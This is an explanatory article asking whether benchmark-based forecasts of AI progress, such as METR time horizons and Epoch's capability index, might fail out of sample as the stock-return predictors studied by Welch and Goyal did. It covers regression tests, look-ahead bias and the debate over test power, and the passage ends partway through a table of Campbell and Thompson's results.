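# Do benchmark-based forecasts of AI progress fail out of sample, as stock-market predictors did?

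## What is an out-of-sample test, and what is a benchmark-based forecast?

A benchmark-based forecast of AI progress uses existing AI systems' scores on fixed sets of test tasks to project what later systems will be able to do, and by when. Planners use such forecasts alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models of how much computing power developers will have. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and concluded that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to check its reliability.

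Financial economists have worked on a similar problem for much longer, looking since at least 1920 for quantities that predict how the stock market will do over the next year. In 2001, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson described the predictability of stock returns as widely accepted. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007; in print 2008) put the leading predictors through the same tests and found that most forecast worse than a simple historical average. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) found much the same for newer predictors, with a few exceptions.

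The question is whether forecasts built on AI benchmarks will fail as stock-market predictors did, fitting past scores well but predicting later systems poorly. Stock returns and AI progress are very different, so the answer depends partly on how much of the finance result, if any, applies to AI.

### In-sample and out-of-sample

The thing Welch and Goyal tried to predict is the equity premium, which is the stock market's return, dividends included, minus the return on short-term government debt. It is roughly what an investor earns for putting up with the risk of shares. A predictor is any quantity known today that might help to forecast a later one. One of the oldest is the ratio of dividends to share prices. When prices are low relative to dividends, the thinking goes, shares are cheap and the returns that follow should be high. Economists usually test an idea like this with a linear regression:

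equity premium in year t = a + b × (predictor at the end of year t − 1) + error

Because the predictor is lagged, an investor could have known its value before the year began. Fitting the regression means choosing a and b to minimize the sum of squared errors over the years in the data. If b is clearly different from zero, the predictor seems to carry information about the following year.

An in-sample test evaluates the regression on the same years used to estimate a and b. This favors the regression. Setting b to zero would make it predict the average of those years, so the fitted version can never do worse than that average, and any chance correlation with the predictor improves the fit. Chance variation in the equity premium is large. Welch and Goyal put the average premium from 1872 to 2005 at 4.85% a year, with a standard deviation of 17.79%, so a typical year's deviation from the average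 was several times the average premium.

An out-of-sample test judges the regression on years that were not used to choose a and b, so the guarantee no longer holds. The most relevant version here uses an expanding window. Suppose records of a predictor begin at the end of 1926. The tester fits the regression to the equity premiums of 1927 to 1946, then uses the predictor's value at the end of 1946 to forecast the premium of 1947. After recording the error, the tester adds 1947 to the data, refits the regression and forecasts 1948. Repeating this through 2005 gives fifty-nine forecasts, each using only what an investor could have known at the time. The tester has to judge how long to wait before the first forecast. Welch and Goyal wanted enough early data for a reliable first estimate and enough later data for a representative test, and one of their choices was to wait twenty years.

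Errors on their own don't mean much without something to compare them with. The baseline is the simple forecast that a predictor has to beat, and in this literature it is the historical average: whatever the equity premium has averaged so far, expect that again. (For a quantity that keeps rising, as AI scores do, a past average would be far too easy to beat, and "no change since the last measurement" or "the same growth as before" are more sensible choices.) The usual measure of success is the out-of-sample R². Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, set it out in a form that is easy to read:

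out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of the regression's squared errors ÷ sum of the baseline's squared errors)

Both the regression and the baseline average use only data from before the period they forecast. A perfect forecast would score 1. A score of zero means the regression did as well as the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse. The score has no lower limit because a regression can be wrong by any amount.

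### A made-up example

Here are five years of invented data, with the dividend yield (dividends divided by price) as the predictor. The first three years serve only to fit the regression.

| Year | Dividend yield at start of year | Equity premium | Regression forecast | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | | |
| 2 | 2% | 8% | | |
| 3 | 3% | 10% | | |
| 4 | 4% | 10% | 16% | 6% |
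| 5 | 5% | 11% | 15% | 7% |

After year 3, the best-fitting line is premium = −4 + 5 × yield. Its in-sample R² is 0.89, meaning that it accounts for 89% of the variation in the three premiums so far. Year 4 opens with a yield of 4%, so the regression forecasts a premium of 16%, while the average of the three past premiums is 6%. The actual premium is 10%, so the regression misses by 6 percentage points and the average by 4.

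The window then expands to include year 4, which flattens the line to −1 + 3.2 × yield and gives a forecast of 15% for year 5. The average rises to 7%. The actual premium is 11%, so both forecasts miss by 4 points. Over the two years, the squared errors sum to 36 + 16 = 52 for the regression and 16 + 16 = 32 for the average. The out-of-sample R² is 1 − 52/32, or about −0.63.

A single regression fitted later to all five years has an in-sample R² of 0.71, so the yield still looks like a strong predictor. Higher yields did go with higher premiums throughout. But the estimated increase in the premium for each point of yield fell from 5 points to 3.2 and then 2.4, and an investor in year 4 had only the first estimate.

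### Backtests, and forecasts made in advance

An expanding window imitates an investor's position, but it is still a backtest, because the tester runs it afterwards on data that already exist. The danger in any backtest is look-ahead information, which nobody could have had on the date of the supposed forecast. Testers can include it by accident. For example, Lettau and Ludvigson proposed a predictor that tracks how far consumption has strayed from its usual relation to wealth and income, and they estimated that relation over the whole sample. With those full-sample estimates, Welch and Goyal's annual test gave an out-of-sample R² of about 0.17, which is very high for this field. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated the relation at each date using only the data up to then, the R² fell to about −0.04.

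Careful bookkeeping can remove that kind of leak, but it can't do much about hindsight, because whoever picks the predictor to test has usually read the history and has some idea of what worked. A forecast published before the outcome avoids both problems, but this method takes longer to test. A backtest can produce fifty-nine annual forecasts in an afternoon, whereas a forecaster who publishes one a year gets one result a year.

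### What AI forecasters measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored, most simply by counting how many they complete. David Rein, a researcher who has built several benchmarks, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that systems usually do very poorly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until the best score close to the maximum, or as close as errors in the tasks allow. At that point, called saturation, the benchmark no longer separates one leading system from another. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as a reading from an instrument, which can change with the benchmark's version, the instructions given to the system, the computing budget for each attempt and the grading method, as well as with the system itself.

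Because single benchmarks saturate quickly, forecasters wanted a scale that would last for years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation takes eight hours. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each system showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. A system's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its curve crosses 50%.

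A two-hour time horizon means that an AI system succeeds at about half of tasks that take people two hours. The system itself is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes, and its chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

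A capability index instead combines benchmarks to get a long scale. The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks, estimating their relative difficulty from systems that have taken more than one. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set them by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Reducing capability to one number is a strong simplification, but the data give it some support. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, so systems that do well on one tend to do well on others.

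### Three kinds of forecast

The simplest forecast extends a trend over time, using the calendar date to predict a later score, time horizon or index value. Kwa and colleagues found that the best time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when it was around 50 minutes. To reach a working month, which they count as 167 hours, it would have to grow about two hundredfold. At that rate, the seven to eight doublings needed would take about four and a half years, until the summer of 2029. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave a range of late 2028 to early 2031. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) extends the trend in an early version of Epoch's index, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 2.65. A rise of 0.55 units a year takes the index to about 4.4 in October 2028.

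A trend forecast can reach far ahead because its predictor is the date, which is known in advance, whereas an investor has to wait until December to learn the year's dividend yield. For the same reason, the forecast depends almost entirely on the slope staying the same. It is easy to backtest in principle, since a forecaster can cut off the data at a past date, refit the line, and compare it with the systems released afterwards.

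Another approach predicts one of a system's scores from its other scores, or from the computing power used to train it. Such a forecast is useful when the predictor is available before the target. Ho and colleagues took systems with known time horizons, fitted a line from index value to the logarithm of the time horizon on a random 60% of them, and checked it on the remaining 40%. They reported an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 when they used a single science benchmark instead of the index. The check was out-of-sample because the 40% had no part in the fit. But a random split puts older and newer systems on both sides, so the result shows that the line can fill gaps in the record and gives little evidence about whether it will hold for systems not yet built. Forecasts from computing power are limited more basically because developers often don't disclose it. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit,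 only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

Some benchmark-based forecasts are expert judgements anchored on scores. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. She started from the longest measured so far, about five hours, and a past trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which implied a little under 20 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The target is as definite as in a trend forecast, but the predictor is the latest score plus whatever else the forecaster knows, weighed without a fixed rule.

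Costa argues that any dated forecast, to be checkable, must specify the quantity it is about, the variable along which progress runs (such as time or computing power), and the threshold that counts as arrival. It should also specify the version of the test. METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, and a forecast made on the old suite could come out differently on the new one. Nobody can backtest Cotra's forecast, because it is a personal judgement, and a person can't set aside what they learned in 2026 the way a regression can be refitted without that year's data. The only fair test of such a judgement is to publish it and compare it with what happens later.

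## What did Welch and Goyal find about predicting stock returns?

Welch and Goyal backtested predictors that other economists had already published, and reported the state of the evidence as of early 2006. The published results were hard to combine because articles used different methods and periods, some contradicted others, and a result could weaken once a few more years of data came in. Journals also prefer positive findings. Most readers believed that returns could be predicted but didn't know exactly what predicted them. A second group of articles accepted the predictors and advised investors on how to use them.

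### One test for all the predictors

Several of the predictors compare share prices with company measures such as dividends, earnings or book value (roughly, what a company is worth according to its accounts). Others are interest rates or gaps between them. The rest include inflation, the volatility of share prices, the amount of new stock companies sell, and the economy's investment relative to its existing capital. Welch and Goyal extended nearly all of these series to the end of 2005, fitted the same kind of lagged regression to each, and compared the forecasts with the historical average return.

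The stock returns go back to 1871, but the data for many predictors start later. Welch and Goyal ran the forecasts in three versions. The first starts forecasting twenty years after a predictor's data begin, the second starts no earlier than 1965, and the third uses no data from before 1927, even to fit the model. The annual figures below come from the first version.

The R² figures they report are adjusted, which means that they include a penalty for each coefficient in the regression. forecastdom's *Replicating Welch & Goyal (2008)*, which reconstructs part of the study from the original data, gives the formula:

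adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (T − 1) ÷ (T − k)

Here T is the number of years judged and k is the number of coefficients. With 114 forecasts and two coefficients, the penalty is small, lowering the dividend-price ratio's out-of-sample R² from about −1.2% to −2.06%. The penalty grows quickly when a regression has many coefficients and few years. Unadjusted in-sample R² can't be negative, but the adjusted version can fall slightly below zero if the predictor explains too little to offset the penalty for its coefficient.

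Welch and Goyal used a bootstrap to judge whether a result was better than luck. This method builds artificial data by reshuffling the real data. Standard significance tables are unreliable here because the samples are small and many predictors move slowly. The dividend-price ratio can stay high or low for decades, so a century of annual data holds only a few big swings. Welch and Goyal generated 10,000 artificial histories in which nothing predicts the equity premium. In each one, the premium is a constant plus a random error, and the predictor drifts about as persistently as the real one did. The random errors come from the actual record, and the procedure preserves any link between the errors in the premium and those in the predictor. A real result is significant at the 5% level if a result as strong appears by chance in fewer than 5% of these histories.

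They also drew a running total for each predictor, adding every year the baseline's squared error minus the regression's. The line rises when the regression forecasts better than the average and falls when it forecasts worse. (In the made-up example above, it would drop by 20 in year 4 and stay flat in year 5.) This made it possible to ask four things of a good predictor:

- It is significant in-sample and does reasonably well out-of-sample over the whole period.
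- Its line generally rises, though not every year.
- The rise doesn't come from one short or unusual stretch.
- The line keeps rising over the last few decades.

### Annual forecasts

No single predictor met all four conditions in the annual data, and most met none. The table gives the main results as adjusted R², in percent. The last thirty years are 1976 to 2005.

| Predictor | In-sample, all years | Out-of-sample, all years | In-sample, last 30 years | Out-of-sample, last 30 years |
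|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.49 | −2.06 | −4.80 | −15.14 |
| Dividend yield | 0.91 | −1.93 | −5.52 | −20.79 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1.08 | −1.78 | −2.08 | −5.98 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.20 | −1.72 | −12.37 | −29.31 |
| Investment-capital ratio | 6.63 | −1.77 | −8.09 | −18.02 |
| Net new shares ÷ market value | 8.15 | −5.07 | −5.14 | −8.63 |
| Shares as a portion of all new issues | 9.15 | 2.04 | −10.36 | −15.33 |
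| All variables together | 13.81 | −139.03 | – | – |
| Best past model each year | – | −22.50 | – | −43.40 |

(The dividend-price ratio divides dividends by the share price at the end of the same period, and the dividend yield divides them by the price at its start. Both are in logarithms.)

The dividend-price ratio, the best-known case, had no significant relation with the next year's equity premium from 1872 to 2005, even in-sample. The same was true of eleven other predictors. Some had been significant earlier, and the dividend and earnings ratios lost their full-sample significance only in the 1990s, so the articles that first proposed these predictors may have been right about the data available at the time.

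Out of sample, the dividend-price ratio's typical error over the full period was only about 0.11 percentage points a year larger than the historical average's. An investor relying on the ratio would have done fairly well from the Second World War to 1975, had mixed results until the mid-1990s, and done badly after that. Share prices rose much faster than dividends in the 1990s, so on monthly data the fitted relation predicted a negative equity premium from January 1992 onward, eight years before the market's peak. forecastdom reproduced the full-period result exactly and got −15.22% for the last thirty years, against Welch and Goyal's −15.14%, so there is little doubt about the calculation.

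Book-to-market was significant in-sample at the 6% level and forecast returns very well until the early 1970s. But its in-sample figure for the last thirty years is −12.37%. A plain average described those years better than the regression did, even though the regression was fitted to all the data up to 2005, including those thirty years. Investors' lack of later data therefore does not fully explain the failure, because one straight line could not fit both the early and the late decades even with all the data.

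Combining the predictors didn't help. A regression on all the variables together had one of the best in-sample scores, 13.81%, and by far the worst annual out-of-sample score, −139.03%. The penalty for extra coefficients accounts for part of that, but the typical forecast error was also almost 6 percentage points a year larger than the average's. The regression did badly because its first forecasts relied on more than a dozen coefficients estimated from about twenty annual observations, enough coefficients to fit a lot of noise. Shrinking the coefficients toward zero may help. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) does this by adding columns of random numbers to fifteen of these predictors, and reports its strongest gains for annual forecasts.

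Welch and Goyal also tested switching to whichever model had been working. For each year, they picked the combination of predictors with the smallest forecast errors so far, out of every possible combination (ten predictors would give 1,024), and used it to forecast the next year. This did well until 1976 and badly afterwards, for an overall score of −22.50%. Having a few successful predictors on a list is useful only to someone who can identify them in advance, and past forecast errors didn't help with that.

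The results were similar in monthly data and with other definitions of the ratios. In monthly data, eight of eighteen predictors were significant in-sample, but only one, the share of stock in companies' new issues, also beat the average out-of-sample without further restrictions on the forecasts. Welch and Goyal then tried 90 variations on the dividend and earnings ratios, using totals over several years instead of one. Of these, 27 were significant in-sample. Five of the 27 also had positive and significant out-of-sample results, but none of the five worked well in the last three decades.

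### The oil shock and the years after it

Much of the predictors' earlier success came from a single fall and recovery in the stock market between 1973 and 1975. During the recession that followed the jump in oil prices, the S&P 500 fell 41%, from 108.29 in October 1973 to 63.54 in September 1974. By June 1975 it had risen 50%, to 95.19.

Squaring the errors gives years with large misses a lot of weight. If the baseline, the historical average, misses by 40 percentage points in one year, that adds 1,600 to its total squared error, as much as sixteen years of 10-point misses. A predictor that happened to beat the historical average during the oil shock of 1973–75 could therefore keep a lead for decades, even if it was useless the rest of the time. The oil shock accounted for about half of the investment-capital ratio's gains and more than half of the dividend-price ratio's out-of-sample gains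 over its best stretch, 1937 to 1984. There were exceptions, including the dividend yield, whose performance depended little on it.

It is unclear whether these years should count for less. They were consecutive years in a single unusual event, so they are closer to one success than to three. But an investor would have been very glad of a warning in 1973, and nobody could have known beforehand that the period would be unusual. Welch and Goyal did not want to dismiss the episode or rely on it. They wondered whether economists would have been as willing to set those years aside as unusual if the predictors had failed in them.

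The results are clearer for 1976 to 2005, when no model that used only information available at the time beat the historical average in the annual tests.

Most of these predictors forecast well early and poorly late, which is hard to explain by rough estimates alone. An expanding window starts with little data, so its first estimates of a and b are rough, and its forecasts should start badly and improve as data accumulates. Campbell and Thompson, among others, objected that out-of-sample tests too often miss predictors that are real, but a shortage of data would normally hurt the early forecasts most. Late failure fits better with a relation that had changed or was never more than luck.

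### The consumption-wealth ratio

Lettau and Ludvigson's predictor, the earlier example of look-ahead information, seemed to be an exception. It measures the gap between consumption and the level that wealth and income would usually imply. These three quantities tend to move together over long periods. When consumption is unusually high relative to the other two, households may be spending in advance because they expect good returns on their investments. If so, the gap should predict the equity premium.

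Building the predictor takes two steps. The first is to estimate the usual relation:

consumption = α + βₐ × wealth + βᵧ × income + short-run terms + error

The short-run terms are changes in wealth and income in nearby periods (two years before and after in the annual version). The predictor is consumption minus βₐ × wealth minus βᵧ × income. The second step is the ordinary regression of next year's equity premium on this predictor.

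Lettau and Ludvigson ran a test that they called out-of-sample, in which they refitted the second step at each date using an expanding window. But they estimated βₐ and βᵧ only once, on the entire sample. Whether households in 1970 appear to have been spending more than usual therefore depends partly on how consumption, wealth and income behaved in the 1980s and 1990s, which an investor in 1970 could not have known.

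In Welch and Goyal's annual data from 1945 to 2005, the whole-sample version had an out-of-sample R² of 16.78%, slightly higher than its in-sample R² of 15.72%. Its typical error was 1.61 percentage points a year smaller than the historical average's. No other predictor in the annual tests did nearly as well. Removing the look-ahead information lowered the out-of-sample R² to −4.33% for the whole period, and from 7.60% to −12.39% for the last thirty years.

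The forecasting regression was the same in both versions, so all of the difference comes from look-ahead information in two coefficients. This kind of leak is easy to miss because the regression itself looks sound, so readers also have to check how the predictor was made.

This means an investor could not have earned the gains in the original annual result, but the economic idea could still be right. Households may have a better sense of their own finances than an economist working from national accounts, and for five-year returns even the version without look-ahead had a significant out-of-sample R² of 9.10%.

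A later version had a similar but smaller problem. It put consumption, wealth and income into a monthly regression as separate predictors, which made the first step unnecessary. When Campbell and Thompson tested it, they assumed that investors had each period's figures immediately, though the US government publishes them one to two months later. Welch and Goyal found that, under this assumption, a hypothetical investor who used the forecasts gained the equivalent of about 0.06% a month. With a one-month delay, the investor lost the equivalent of about 0.12% a month.

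### Two possible exceptions

The proportion of companies' new issues made up of shares rather than debt was the only predictor with a significant annual out-of-sample result that used no look-ahead information. Its out-of-sample R² was 2.04%. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler had proposed it in 2000 as evidence of how companies behave. They reasoned that if managers sell stock when it is expensive, heavy selling should come before poor returns.

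The evidence for this predictor was fragile, though. It did well during the oil shock and would not have been significant without those years. Over the last thirty years, it scored −15.33%. Studies reached different conclusions about it because their data ended in slightly different years. Welch and Goyal reserved judgement on whether it could predict returns, but accepted that it might still describe how companies had behaved in the past.

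The investment-capital ratio failed, like the rest, to predict returns one year ahead, but it did better at five years. It divides investment by the existing stock of capital, and high values tend to come before poor stock returns. In forecasts of the total premium over five years, continuously compounded, it had an R² of 33.99% in-sample and 12.99% out-of-sample, and the out-of-sample figure was 28.00% in the last thirty years. Much of this performance came from the fall in share prices after 2000.

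| Forecast made in | Years covered | Actual premium | Historical average's forecast | Investment-capital ratio's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1996–2000 | 58% | 30% | 22% |
| 1996 | 1997–2001 | 27% | 31% | 9% |
| 1997 | 1998–2002 | −23% | 31% | −1% |
| 1998 | 1999–2003 | −19% | 33% | −9% |
| 1999 | 2000–2004 | −25% | 34% | −7% |
| 2000 | 2001–2005 | −8% | 34% | −6% |

From 1997 on, the ratio's forecasts were negative while the historical average still forecast more than 30%. That is impressive, but the four good rows are nearly the same event counted four times, because each five-year period shares four years with the next. The data begin in 1947 and the first twenty years are used for fitting, so only about eight non-overlapping five-year periods remain. Welch and Goyal called the result promising but declined to endorse it until there were more data.

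Welch and Goyal took their variables from published articles and tested them partly on the same years of data that had led the original researchers to propose them, which favored all the predictors. A stricter test would use only the years after each article was published, but in 2006 there were few such years for the newer variables.

### The follow-up

For the follow-up, Goyal and colleagues collected 29 variables from 26 articles published after the original study and tested them, along with the original 17, on data to the end of 2021. UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest* describes the method used in the 2021 working paper, which had data to the end of 2020. They first tried to reproduce each article's findings on its own data, succeeding for all but two, which had data problems, and then extended every series. The articles' own data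 had ended between 2000 and 2017, so most of the years in the new tests were ones the original researchers had already used. According to the working paper, all that the predictors had to do in the added years "was not to 'screw up' badly".

In the published version of their paper, Goyal and colleagues report that more than a third of the 29 newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample. Half of the rest performed poorly out of sample. At most nine or ten therefore passed both checks, and Goyal and colleagues say only that "a small number" still did reasonably well. In an earlier abstract, they wrote more harshly that a majority of variables had lost their in-sample support and that much of the literature seemed obsolete. The published wording is safer to rely on. Almost all the original findings could be reproduced, so the problem was mostly that relations present in the original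 data later weakened, rather than that the original work was careless.

The working paper singled out five of the 46 variables as survivors, two of them from the original 17:

- Growth in consumer spending in the fourth quarter. Strong growth tends to come before a poor year for stocks.
- Accruals, the part of companies' reported profits that they have not yet received in cash, added up across the market.
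- Credit standards, from a Federal Reserve survey. Poor returns tend to follow easy lending.
- The investment-capital ratio.
- The interest rate on Treasury bills. High rates tend to come before lower returns.

Welch's website gives the figures behind *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, a working paper by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov. They include each predictor's coefficient in the first and second halves of its data, a simple check on whether the relation held steady. The table compares the five predictors that survived with four that failed. The t-statistic measures how far a coefficient is from zero relative to its uncertainty, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are usually significant. The frequencies differ between rows, so the coefficients and R² figures cannot be compared across them.

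| Predictor | First-half coefficient | Second-half coefficient | In-sample t-statistic | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals | 4.70 | 7.16 | 2.98 | 16.68% |
| Fourth-quarter consumption growth | −3.46 | −4.78 | −1.77 | 6.85% |
| Credit standards | −2.20 | −1.24 | −1.65 | 2.61% |
| Investment-capital ratio | −2.17 | −0.93 | −3.42 | 2.26% |
| Treasury-bill rate | −0.50 | −0.26 | −1.71 | 0.14% |
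| *Failed:* book-to-market ratio | 1.02 | −0.02 | 0.95 | −1.35% |
| *Failed:* variance risk premium | 1.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 | −8.88% |
| *Failed:* consumption-wealth ratio | 2.64 | −0.54 | 0.51 | −11.57% |
| *Failed:* shares as a portion of new issues | −8.05 | 2.03 | −1.65 | −15.68% |

(The positive sign for accruals means that high accruals came before higher returns. UCLA Anderson Review describes the relation the other way round. The variance risk premium is the gap between the volatility implied by option prices and the volatility that actually occurs.)

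The coefficients of the five predictors that survived kept the same sign in both halves of the sample, although three of them shrank by about half. The coefficients of the four that failed fell to almost nothing or changed sign. A predictor could also have a steady coefficient and forecast poorly out of sample. The one that Atanasov, Møller and Priestley proposed in 2020 had coefficients of −1.84 and −1.57 and a t-statistic of −3.57, but its out-of-sample R² was −1.17%.

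The five measure spending, investment, lending, interest rates and company accounts, and none uses share prices. The ratios of dividends, earnings and book value to price all did poorly. This might mean that predictors tied to the business cycle are more reliable, but five is a small number, and other predictors of that type failed, including growth in industrial production and the share of housing in consumer spending.

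UCLA Anderson Review notes that the survivors also had the fewest citations. The variance risk premium had the most and failed every test. If many investors learn of a predictor and trade on it, prices adjust and the predictor stops working, so obscurity could have protected the survivors. This explanation is plausible, though citations only roughly measure what traders know. With 46 candidates, a few might also have survived by luck.

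The five surviving variables have weaknesses that Welch and Goyal would have criticized in 2008. Most of the success of accruals came from the years 2000 to 2002, and much of the success of credit standards came from the first four years of its test. UCLA Anderson Review also reports that the three economists turned the forecasts into simple investment strategies and compared them with buying and holding shares. None of the five did significantly better, though consumption growth came out slightly ahead in three of four strategies. Half of all 46 variables lost money in the simplest strategy, which bet on or against the market according to the forecast.

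Only one of the two possible exceptions from 2008 survived the update. The portion of shares in new issues had been the only predictor with a significant annual result that an investor could have used, but its out-of-sample R² in the updated annual test was −15.68% in one version and −0.32% in another. The investment-capital ratio was one of the five survivors, with a significant result in quarterly data. It forecast poorly from 1975 to 1998 and better after that, so some of the improvement came in years that Welch and Goyal had already seen.

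All of these tests concern the average expected return. A predictor could fail them and still help to forecast risk, such as how large the losses in a bad year are likely to be. *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024) notes that the historical average remains hard to beat, but cites 2016 work by Ji Hyung Lee which found that many of the same variables help to predict other parts of the range of possible returns.

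## Does out-of-sample failure show that a predictor was never real?

A regression can forecast less accurately than the historical average because its predictor is worthless, because the coefficient on a real predictor is poorly estimated, or because a relation that held for decades has stopped holding. Economists who defended predictability mostly accepted Welch and Goyal's calculations but disputed what those calculations implied.

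### Real predictors can fail the test

A test's power is its chance of detecting a relation that exists. Out-of-sample tests have limited power because the regression has to estimate one more coefficient than the historical average does, and errors in that estimate make the forecasts worse. If a predictor truly explains a share R² of the variation in returns, then after T years of data, roughly:

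expected out-of-sample R² ≈ true R² − 1/T

Estimation error lowers out-of-sample R² by about 5 percentage points with 20 years of data and 1 point with 100 years. A predictor with a true R² of 3% should therefore forecast worse than the historical average for about the first thirty years and slightly better after that. This assumes that the predictor varies freely from one period to the next. The reduction can be larger for slow-moving predictors such as the dividend-price ratio. A worthless predictor should have a negative out-of-sample R² on average, so an R² of exactly zero is weak evidence in a predictor's favor, as Campbell and Thompson note.

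Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, studied the loss of power more formally. They set both kinds of test to give false alarms 10% of the time and simulated real relations of ten different strengths. The out-of-sample tests used between 30% and 70% of the data for the first estimate. The in-sample tests detected the relation more often in every case. In-sample tests use all the data, and a one-sided version can also use theory about the direction of the effect. Inoue and Kilian concluded that economists had probably rejected many good models because of weak out-of-sample results.

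Inoue and Kilian also challenged the belief that out-of-sample tests protect against data mining. A researcher who runs a backtest sees the result before publishing and can try another predictor if it is bad. When they corrected both in-sample and out-of-sample tests for a search over two candidate predictors, the one-sided in-sample test still had more power, but two-sided in-sample tests were sometimes more powerful than expanding-window tests and sometimes less. Their results apply to large samples, and they accepted that out-of-sample tests are suited to a different question, whether a forecaster could have used the relation at the time.

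Cochrane (2007), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, defended the dividend yield in particular. Share prices can be high relative to dividends because dividends are about to grow quickly or because future returns will be low. If the ratio varies without drifting off forever, it has to predict at least one of the two. For logarithms of the yield, returns and dividend growth, this gives an approximate identity:

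return coefficient = 1 − ρφ + dividend-growth coefficient

φ is the fraction of an unusual yield that persists into the next year, about 0.94, and ρ is a constant of about 0.96. The two coefficients must therefore differ by about 0.09. In data from 1927 to 2004, the return coefficient was 0.097 and the dividend-growth coefficient was 0.008, so almost all of the variation in the yield was associated with later returns.

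If returns were unpredictable, the dividend-growth coefficient would have to be about −0.09. Cochrane simulated such a market and found that dividend growth looked as unpredictable as it does in the real data only 1–2% of the time. A return coefficient as large as the real one came up about 20% of the time, so it was much weaker evidence on its own. Erik Hjalmarsson and Tamás Kiss later disputed whether dividend growth adds anything to the best tests on returns, and Cochrane replied in *The Dog and the Straw Man* (2021).

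Cochrane then ran Welch and Goyal's test in a simulated market where predictable changes in returns caused all of the variation in the dividend yield. The regression beat the historical average in only about 20% of the runs, and in 30–40% of them it did even worse than in the real data. The yield's poor record is therefore quite normal for a real predictor, at least when judged only by its total score.

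### When the failures happened

Welch and Goyal replied mainly that their predictors failed late, whereas estimation error should hurt the early forecasts most. They added that a test giving less weight to the early forecasts would have more power and make the models look even worse.

Welch and Goyal also thought that their critics had measured power incorrectly. For the book-to-market ratio, they simulated histories in which the predictor had a real and stable relation with returns, as strong as the one estimated from the actual data. The out-of-sample test gave a significant positive result in 42% of them. But economists wouldn't normally propose a predictor without in-sample support, so Welch and Goyal also looked only at the histories in which the in-sample test was significant. The out-of-sample test succeeded in 67% of those.

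The out-of-sample test can have 67% power among histories that pass the in-sample test and 42% power among all histories. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 histories pass the in-sample test, a number made up for illustration. If 402 of those also pass the out-of-sample test, its power among them is 67%. If another 18 histories pass only the out-of-sample test, then 420 of the 1,000 pass it, or 42%.

The 67% figure is more relevant to a published predictor, but even then a real book-to-market relation would fail a third of the time. The investment-capital ratio and net new shares also failed, and their equivalent figures were 77% and 78%. If the three tests were independent, three real predictors would all fail less than 2% of the time. But the tests cover much of the same market history, so they aren't independent and the true probability is higher.

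Welch and Goyal make a stronger claim about the book-to-market ratio that is hard to follow. They report that the ratio beat the average in 78% of simulations, counting wins that were not statistically significant, and that it never did as badly in a simulation as it did in the real data. But in the real data it fell short of the average by only about 0.01 percentage points a year, so it is strange that it did not fall short by at least that much in any of the other 22% of simulations.

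The timing argument is better but not conclusive. Campbell and Thompson found in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, the working-paper version of their article, that a real predictor with a stable coefficient is quite likely to forecast poorly for a long time. The dividend and earnings ratios could therefore have failed in the 1990s by chance. That explanation is less convincing for the other predictors, many of which did badly over three decades, not just in the late 1990s. A separate test also rejected stability for all of Welch and Goyal's monthly models and most of their annual ones.

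### Ruling out implausible forecasts

Campbell and Thompson argued that no sensible investor would have used some of the forecasts in these tests. In the early 1930s, for example, shares were cheap relative to earnings, which should have meant high future returns. But the estimated coefficient had the wrong sign, so the regression forecast a negative equity premium.

They added two rules. If the coefficient has the wrong sign, the investor uses the historical average instead. If the forecast premium is negative, the investor sets it to zero. The table shows out-of-sample R², in percent, before and after applying both rules.

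| Predictor | Monthly, no rules | Monthly, both rules | Annual, no rules | Annual, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.65 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 5.63 |
| Ten-year earnings ÷ price | 0.33 | 0.43 | 7.89 | 7.85 |
| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43 | 0.00 | −3.38 | 1.39 |
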